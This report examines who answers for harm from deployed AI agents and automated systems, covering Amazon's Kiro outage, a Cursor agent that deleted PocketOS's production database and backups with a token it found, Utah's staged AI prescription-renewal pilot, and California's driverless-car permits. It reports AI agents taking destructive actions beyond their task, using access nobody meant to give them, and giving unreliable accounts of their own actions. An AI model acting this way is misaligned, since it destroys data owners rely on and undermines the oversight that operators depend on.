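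The company records the result in an "operating envelope", which lists the permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts, tools and data the agent may use, any approvals it needs, how long the mandate lasts, and what leads to escalation or revocation. A level from 0 to 4 summarises how independent the agent is. At level 2, a person must approve every consequential action, while level 3 exempts a defined class of actions. The envelope overrides the level because an agent with a $20 limit and one with a $2,000 limit can have the same level.

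The paper uses the example of a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and arranges payments. The bank has adequate identity checks and payment systems, but nobody has tested them with the assistant, and several controls don't exist yet. The decision is therefore to allow engineering and testing but not a launch. If the bank closes these gaps, the assistant could start at level 2, with the client approving each payment. Each approval covers an exact payee and amount, and the payment system rejects the payment if either changes. The bank must also test what happens when a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, because an agent that tried again would pay twice.

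The client consents to the payment but cannot judge whether the bank's agent is safe. Cuneo and colleagues distinguish this consent from the bank's own authorisation. Without that distinction, the bank could use the client's consent to avoid responsibility whenever a payment went wrong.

Under AI-GRACE, a company can narrow the envelope or suspend the agent as a protective measure, but widening the envelope requires a new decision. A record without failures counts in favour of widening only if the monitoring could have detected them. This requirement would have made the "no serious failure" conditions in the software policy above stricter. The paper states that nobody has validated the framework empirically. Its bank example shows that the method is coherent, whereas ExxonMobil's two systems at least show their method in use.

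Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued similar official guidance for deployers in 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Cuneo and colleagues' summary, it covers risk boundaries, human accountability, and technical and non-technical measures. A Singaporean firm writing its first agent policy could therefore consult it on human accountability as well as technical controls.

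### Amazon's December 2025 interruption

Amazon's experience shows how hard it can be to establish who was responsible, even in a company with mature engineering procedures. Both sides of the later dispute agree that an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, in December 2025, and that an engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent.

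The Financial Times reported much more in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that compared the two accounts, they said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

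Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption hit one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon didn't say in its reply how long the interruption lasted or address the reported deletion. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

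The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their tone suggests. A role with excessive permissions could let an agent delete something it shouldn't, and an agent acting without step-by-step approval could use those permissions before anyone noticed. Amazon's explanation makes it less likely that a model malfunction was the only cause, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the incident. Blame often falls on the person nearest an accident, here the engineer using the tool. But Amazon, as the deployer, decides what its roles allow, and it didn't say in its statement who configured this one or who was supposed to check it.

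Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Under the policy above, this moves some work from level 3 back to level 2. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. The level of protection also depends greatly on whether a colleague approves a role once or reads each change.

### Did Amazon require senior approval for AI-assisted changes?

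In early March 2026, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a week, and one locked customers out of checkout for about six hours, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon devoted its weekly retail technology meeting to the outages.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for the meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, reportedly wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

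Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The sign-off rule is a reported plan that Amazon denies adopting.

The reports and the denial may both be accurate. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents, reported by several outlets, that required engineers to get extra approvals for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. If those approvals applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, Amazon could have tightened review and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. Amazon's public statement doesn't mention the reset.

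Amazon confirms that one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that no AI-written code was involved, that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. "Unrelated" seems too strong because the engineer was acting on the tool's advice, though the engineer could have checked it and Amazon's systems could have contained the damage.

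A policy restricting only what agents may do in production would not have covered this incident, because a person made the mistake. Zheng and colleagues anticipate this problem at A2, where an agent that only gives advice can still make people's decisions worse. The remedy is probably to control the change itself, whether a person or an agent suggested it.

Requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change by junior engineers would have had a drawback too, because it would have added to the time they already spend on AI output. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they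 "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is only one person's impression, but a sign-off rule would need to prevent that failure.

Staff also reported pressure to use AI more. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an Amazon leaderboard that ranked employees by their AI use, and some reportedly ran the company's internal tool on trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon told staff that the figures wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers were tracking the figures anyway. The company later closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and waste, and one admitted having cheated after being told by managers that they weren't using AI enough.

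None of these reports links the leaderboard to an outage. But a company that visibly counts AI use but not careful review gives its engineers a reason to hurry, so it seems unfair to blame a resulting mistake on user error alone.

### An agent with a key nobody meant to give it

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored alongside it with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day.

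The agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions. The Verge also warns that some of the story comes from the chatbot's explanation of itself, which may be unreliable. Cuneo and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's account of an action from the record kept by the system that executed it. Railway's record of the request would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

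In another deletion that year, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database of course material after a setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat his live site as safe to remove. Nolan reports that Grigorev wrote he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. Grigorev knowingly gave his agent that freedom, whereas Crane gave his a task in a test environment, and it got production access through a token that happened to be accessible.

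Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single request wipe a volume without confirmation, its tokens worked across environments, and it kept backups on the same volume as the live data. It had also been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. Crane has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but Railway could have fixed these faults more easily than he could. PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and had no sufficiently recent backup elsewhere.

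The rental businesses had chosen neither the agent nor the token. As their supplier, PocketOS answered to them regardless of whether Railway or Cursor was more at fault. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane described 30 hours of chaos at his company, which has since recovered its data.

Naming an owner would have made little difference at PocketOS, where the founder was clearly in charge. A written rule against deleting data would not have helped much either, unless something outside the agent enforced it. The company needed to keep a register of its credentials as well as its agents, and to test what each credential could do. If the token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have refused the request to delete the volume.

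## How did Utah let an AI renew prescriptions in stages?

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a company would normally be breaking the law if its AI renewed prescriptions by itself. Utah has agreed to let one company do this in stages, in return for reports, medical review and continued liability. The body that grants permission is outside the company, unlike a company's own risk department, and can withdraw that permission.

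Doctronic, whose chatbot has answered health questions since 2023, is both the developer and the deployer of the system. It operates with permission from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time (an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox) if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

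The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, it was signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends the patient's pharmacy a prescription for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If the dose doesn't match or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a doctor.

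The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. But it can renew about 190 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners.

### What the state stopped enforcing

The Division promised not to act against Doctronic under the unlawful conduct part of the licensing code, which covers practising without a licence. The promise applies only to renewals made as the company's proposal describes, and only while the company keeps to the agreement. It does not cover Doctronic's other services.

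The state also relaxed its telehealth rules. It treats the AI as meeting several of them if the AI follows the steps in the proposal, and it doesn't require the AI to create a medical record or give the patient access to one.

A third concession protects doctors. Every renewal goes out under a doctor's name, and the Division will not discipline a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber. A doctor who deals directly with the patient loses this protection. A doctor who reads a case and carelessly approves it may not be covered either, since they did more than serve as the named prescriber.

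All other law continues to apply, including privacy law. The relief lasts 12 months.

### What Doctronic owes in return

Each month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed with the AI. It must also include any complaints and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must report harm to patients, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement does not require it to call patients a month later to ask how they are.

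Doctronic also indemnifies the office and the Division against claims arising from the pilot. If the office let the AI advance too early and a patient sued, Doctronic would bear the cost. The officials who decide when the AI advances therefore risk little money, though they could still lose their reputations or their programme.

Patients keep their legal remedies. The agreement repeats this in two places, and it makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service.

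Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic's protection then stops. If the company falls short of a duty, the office can first demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't good enough. The office doesn't have to prove a violation to end the agreement, which gives it more power than most regulators have over a licence holder. But it may be reluctant to use that power, because doing so would end an experiment it designed and announced.

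### The three phases

In the agreement as signed, the AI moves from prior review to retrospective review and then to sampling:

1. A doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to a person.

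Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, reported in March that they would review renewals for the first 250 patients, which matches the signed contract. A contract change described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains most of the difference. Each medication group now advances separately once 250 prescriptions have been filled within it. The FAQ doesn't date the change, so Fortune may have been describing a plan not yet written into the contract.

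The change matters because 250 patients across about 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. If nearly all of the first 250 had been taking blood pressure tablets and statins, the AI could then have renewed a blood thinner without prior review, even though no doctor had ever checked its decisions on blood thinners.

Doctronic's proposal also lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. Although the office must approve each group's move to the second phase, the signed agreement doesn't specify how well the AI has to do. This discretion lets officials weigh one dangerous mistake more heavily than ten trivial ones, but it also means that a doctor or patient reading the agreement can't tell whether the office approved a move too easily.

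Later agreements are more specific. Legion Health's pilot renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. A briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the pass marks for the pilot's first two phases. Nolla Health's AI makes new treatment decisions, because it diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. The office's FAQ sets out stricter phases for pilots that make such decisions. A "hard stop" in these phases is a rule that forces the AI to hand over to a person.

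| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Pilots that start treatment, such as Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | First 250 patients; later, first 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent doctors |
| Mark for leaving it | No number in the signed text | Above 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
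| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Mark for leaving it | No number in the signed text | Above 99% agreement | Not given in the FAQ |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

In the newest pilots, the AI also returns to full prior review after a severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours. Doctronic's signed agreement does not make this return automatic, although the office could order it.

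### How much can 250 cases prove?

Legion's first gate requires agreement above 98%, so the AI can have at most four disagreements in 250. A fifth would bring agreement down to exactly 98%.

Suppose that doctors would disagree with the AI in 3% of cases over the long run. It would average 7.5 disagreements in 250 cases, but it might be lucky. If the cases are independent, the chance of exactly *k* disagreements in *n* cases at a true rate *p* is

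C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 disagreements gives about 13%. An AI that is clearly worse than the mark would therefore pass about one time in eight.

The second gate allows at most 9 disagreements in 1,000. The same sum gives these chances of passing each gate:

| True disagreement rate | At most 4 in 250 | At most 9 in 1,000 |
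|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.001% |

The first gate can also fail an AI that should pass. An AI with a true rate of 1% fails about one time in nine.

The second gate is much better than the first at separating good systems from bad ones, but only after the renewals have gone out. An AI that passed the first gate with a 3% rate of disputed decisions would make about 30 more in the second phase before failing. Some of those would be needless refusals, and a doctor can often correct a wrong renewal with a phone call, but a call can't undo an internal bleed. Shavit and colleagues suggested retrospective review for actions that are easy to reverse, and a wrong renewal is reversible only until it harms the patient.

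Serious errors are harder to measure because they should be rare. An AI that makes no serious errors in 250 cases could still have a true rate as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the coding agent's 300 clean deployments. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors, and Doctronic's co-founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year. If there were no serious errors in all 1,250 cases of the first two phases, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 24 serious errors per 10,000 renewals.

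The last phase is weakest at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error a month. Doctors who read 10% of the cases would find such an error about once every ten months, and doctors who read 5% about once every twenty. To find these errors, the state would depend more on complaints, pharmacists and hospitals than on these reviews.

### Agreement with a doctor is not the same as safety

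Both of Legion's marks measure how often a doctor agrees with the AI. If doctors would refuse one request in a hundred, a program that approved every request would agree with them 99% of the time and miss every patient who should have been refused. Doctronic's monthly reports are better on this point because they must include separate agreement rates for acceptances and refusals.

An overall agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Needlessly referring a healthy patient on allergy tablets to a doctor lowers the rate as much as renewing a blood thinner for someone with a stomach ulcer. The newest pilots add the condition "no missed hard stops", which comes closer to measuring safety and may justify their lower agreement threshold of 95%.

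Doctors also disagree with one another. In early results that Utah presented to a board, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but disagreement between doctors makes a high pass mark hard to meet. If two careful doctors differ on 3% of cases, an AI as good as either will also differ from its reviewer about 3% of the time. It will then pass Legion's first gate only one time in eight. A company in that position could improve its score by choosing lenient reviewers, without making patients safer.

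The reviewer may also miss the same problems as the AI. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi criticised the pilot in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), they found no evidence in the public materials that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. A reviewer who saw only the AI's file would also miss a failing kidney, and so would agree with the AI.

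These figures describe the version of the AI that the doctors reviewed. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it. That is sensible, but a new version may make different mistakes, which would make 250 good decisions by the old version weaker evidence about the new one. The phase rules have no provision for restarting the count after an update, whereas Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would lapse. A remedy that takes less work would be to run the new version on the logged cases and have doctors read only those where its decision changed.

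An AI service's early record is also less informative about later patients if they differ from the first ones. People who try a new service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

### What happened between January and September 2026

The Nonalgorithmic article also reports figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained from the state and that KUER, a public radio station, published on October 22. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety concerns.

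Doctronic has publicly reported that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no adverse events occurred. The state has begun checking the company's figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians.

The two sets of figures can both be right. The rate implied by the 13 flags depends on how many renewals the doctors reviewed. If all 13 came from the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is at least 2.2%. If doctors reviewed all 2,317 requests, it is about 0.6%. A flag also does not mean a patient was harmed, because during prior review a doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets it. An agreement rate of 97% would fail both of Legion's gates if the two companies measure agreement in the same way.

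"No adverse events" is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about. A patient whose potassium level drifts for three months may never connect the change with a renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after the launch, describes the early months in more detail. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated each disagreement between its AI and the doctors, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

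About three-quarters of requests did not end in a renewal by the AI, which matters mainly because it limits the pilot's benefits. Some of those patients presumably asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or failed an identity check. The AI referred others to a doctor as a precaution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, has described the system as overly cautious, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Too much caution is better than too little in a first phase, but the pilot is meant to save doctors' time, and so far it seems to have saved little.

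### Which phase is the pilot in now?

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July doctors were still reviewing every renewal and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. As of late October, the office's FAQ contained no report that any medication group had moved to a later stage.

Probably few drug groups could have reached the required 250 renewals. If only renewals completed by the AI count, fewer than 600 completions would be enough for two groups at most. A group that makes up a tenth of the volume would get fewer than seven renewals a month and need more than three years to reach 250. The stricter rule protects patients on rarely requested drugs by keeping a doctor involved. The drawback is that the doctor would have to stay involved more or less permanently, unless many more people use the service.

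The pilot's signed agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025 and allows a single extension of up to a year, while the FAQ mentions up to two. The FAQ gives October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's term and says that continuing would require a decision by the office, but it doesn't record one. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open on November 19, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the state extended the agreement.

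Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement grants that authority only for the phases that follow prior review.

Utah has kept adding pilots. In October 2026, the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test AI tools and report back, as the Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported.

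### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division, learned of the pilot only after it was live. On April 20, 2026, it sent a letter with 11 members' names on it that called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its medical argument was that a renewal is a decision in which somebody has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. The board argued that a patient who keeps renewing without this review may spend years on the wrong treatment.

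The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two directors pointed out that the pilot was in its first phase, so a licensed doctor was approving every renewal. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The directors reminded the board members that their role was advisory, and invited them to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

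The reply is convincing about April but much less so about the later phases, because the board mainly objected to renewals that no doctor assesses first, and those begin when the first phase ends. The state's best answer to that objection is the gate, but the Doctronic agreement sets no pass mark for it.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a better defence of the later phases by comparing the AI with how renewals actually happen. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with limited attention to recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency supply of a non-controlled drug based on their own records, without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and without the AI they may not get a renewal at all.

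The memo openly describes the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist meets the patient, and an emergency doctor examines them. A full medical history is also most useful for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for. The office still decided not to require access to patients' health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and write down why patients decline.

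One of the memo's reasons for playing down the need for records conflicts with its own proposals. It says the drug list excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later, it proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill, and that patients on three anti-clotting drugs should have current laboratory values on file.

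The board got some of what it wanted. The office removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is in some headache pills. The board set up a working group that now meets with the office regularly and comments on new proposals. The memo also proposed that patients on those three clot-preventing drugs answer screening questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at around day 90. Outside pressure therefore made the conditions stricter during the pilot, and the office could change them fairly easily because it had the power to amend or end the agreement.

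Public scrutiny of the office probably also helped, because the office has mixed incentives. The legislature told it both to protect the public and to foster innovation. In its April reply, the state denied promoting any private company. But in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the department's head had spoken of "creating a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI".

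### Who answers to a patient whom a renewal has harmed?

According to the office's FAQ, a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal, patients keep all their rights to sue, and companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The Doctronic documents support parts of this account.

**Insurance.** The signed agreement has no insurance clause. It requires Doctronic to have the "financial resources" to run the service responsibly and to follow any other safeguards the office prescribes. The office's FAQ now describes insurance as a condition of all its agreements, which the office could have imposed on Doctronic as one of those safeguards or through an amendment. Doctronic claims to have an AI malpractice policy, the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The office also permits self-insurance,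 which protects patients only as long as the company can pay.

The state's promise that patients keep their remedies limits what the state can waive, but it doesn't by itself stop Doctronic from asking patients to waive those remedies in a private contract. In its May memo, the office found that the company's terms of service did roughly that. Under these terms, Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", no doctor–patient relationship existed, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap was in practice $200, because a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to exceed it.

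The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The state later listed updated terms among its improvements to the pilot, and the FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But when Jaiswal and colleagues published their criticism at the end of August, they reported terms that still denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court and patients can't combine their claims. They may have read an older version, or Doctronic may have changed less than the state asked for. The memo's proposals don't mention arbitration, so that term could have remained even if the company accepted all of them.

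A court might refuse to enforce such terms against an injured patient. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, told Stanford Law School that courts have not yet worked out this kind of liability, mostly because no one has brought them such a case. Until they do work it out, a lawyer considering a claim over a $4 renewal has to account for the cap and the arbitration clause, and may well turn the patient away.

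The FAQ describes an "accountable practitioner behind every order" and states that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the Division promises not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber. A patient can still try to sue that doctor, but the doctor's licence, which usually gives a signature on a prescription its value, isn't at risk for a renewal the doctor never saw.

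This is partly for a fair reason, since it would be harsh to end a doctor's career over a decision made by software, and few doctors would allow their names to be used on those terms. But the honest description would then be that the company is accountable and the doctor's name is an administrative requirement. Currently, the name on the prescription suggests to the pharmacist that the doctor has accepted more individual responsibility than they have.

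A patient who sues has to show what went wrong, and would normally start with their medical record. The agreement excuses the AI from keeping one, but Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision and keep the logs available for review. These logs would probably be better evidence than a doctor's brief notes, but they belong to the company the patient is suing.

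## What happened when driverless car companies took on more responsibility?

Since April 2018, California has let companies test and run cars with nobody in the driver's seat if they accept duties that differ by stage. Its record of staged permission is therefore much longer than Utah's. Waymo, one permit holder, now provides more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Cruise, another permit holder, lost its permission and later closed its robotaxi service. Both companies built the technology and ran the cars themselves, so neither could blame a crash on how a customer had set up the product.

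### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency.

Few companies have advanced past the first permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reported that 36 companies held the first permit and that only six had ever received the second. Three had received a driverless deployment permit, and only Waymo still held one.

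The California DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the new sequence, and *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contain the detailed duties. The table shows the main duties for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles at each step.

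| Permit | Gate | Financial security | Conduct and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests in controlled conditions; a safety case | Proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages | Keep an approved test driver in the seat; charge no fares; report crashes, system failures, hard braking and miles |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | As above | Provide trained remote staff and a plan for emergency crews; charge no fares; also report cars stuck in traffic |
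| Deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver; an updated safety case | Insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance | Certify that the cars follow traffic law; record sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision; report crashes, system failures, stuck cars and miles |

The mileage gates have the same weakness as Utah's 250 cases. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the urban areas it studied. A car that was no better would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles, so it would usually pass without a crash. The DMV therefore has to rely more on the safety case, which it may ask outside experts to review, and on warning signs such as hard braking. The company itself certifies that it is satisfied its cars are safe.

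Under the 2018 rules, companies had to file fewer reports once they had more freedom. They had to report crashes to the DMV during testing but not after deployment. Companies still reported crashes after deployment, partly because federal rules required it. The 2026 rules require crash reports at every stage, and would still require them if the federal requirement ended.

### Ticketing a car with no driver

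A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, officers in California can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the officer marks the car's behaviour as a clear danger, the company has 24 hours to pass the notice to the DMV. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's steering and braking.

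This duty is a weaker form of accountability than a traffic ticket. A driver pays fines for tickets and can lose their licence after enough of them, but the rules set no penalty for a notice. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy either, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own notices. The California State Assembly considered it unclear what the DMV would do with them.

The duties toward emergency services are more concrete. The California State Assembly counted 1,593 times that a Waymo car stood still for at least two minutes during a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times about moving its cars, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within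 two minutes. Outsiders can check whether a company meets these time limits more easily than whether it keeps a promise to drive safely.

The DMV also has more ways to punish a company. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also limit how many cars the company runs and when, where and in what weather they run, or require a human in the driver's seat again. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it fixed the problem. These powers resemble an arrangement that the DMV had to negotiate with Cruise in 2023.

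### How Cruise lost its permission

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had frozen at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to shut the service down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to prosecutors quoted in Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024).

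Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The company also faced claims that it had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. California then suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without drivers, and Cruise never got it back.

The fines came later and were small for a company of this size:

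- In January 2024, Cruise faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- In September 2024, NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Claims Journal (2024) described the three-year deal, under which prosecutors defer the charge. Cruise also had to cooperate with investigators and send them annual reports, Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* adds.

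The two federal fines totalled $2 million. After the suspension, Cruise replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that its passenger service would not return. GM kept some of the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

Losing permission therefore cost far more than the fines, but the suspension didn't force GM to close the service, as it could have paid for more testing and applied again. Teoh and colleagues write that the crash was enough to reduce public confidence and shut the programme down, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe had done in 2018.

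A threat this large gives a company a strong reason to prevent crashes, but it also makes honest reporting risky. The collision began with another driver's crime, and the federal penalties were for Cruise's reporting. Cruise might still have lost its permit if it had reported everything, because its car had also made a frightening mistake.

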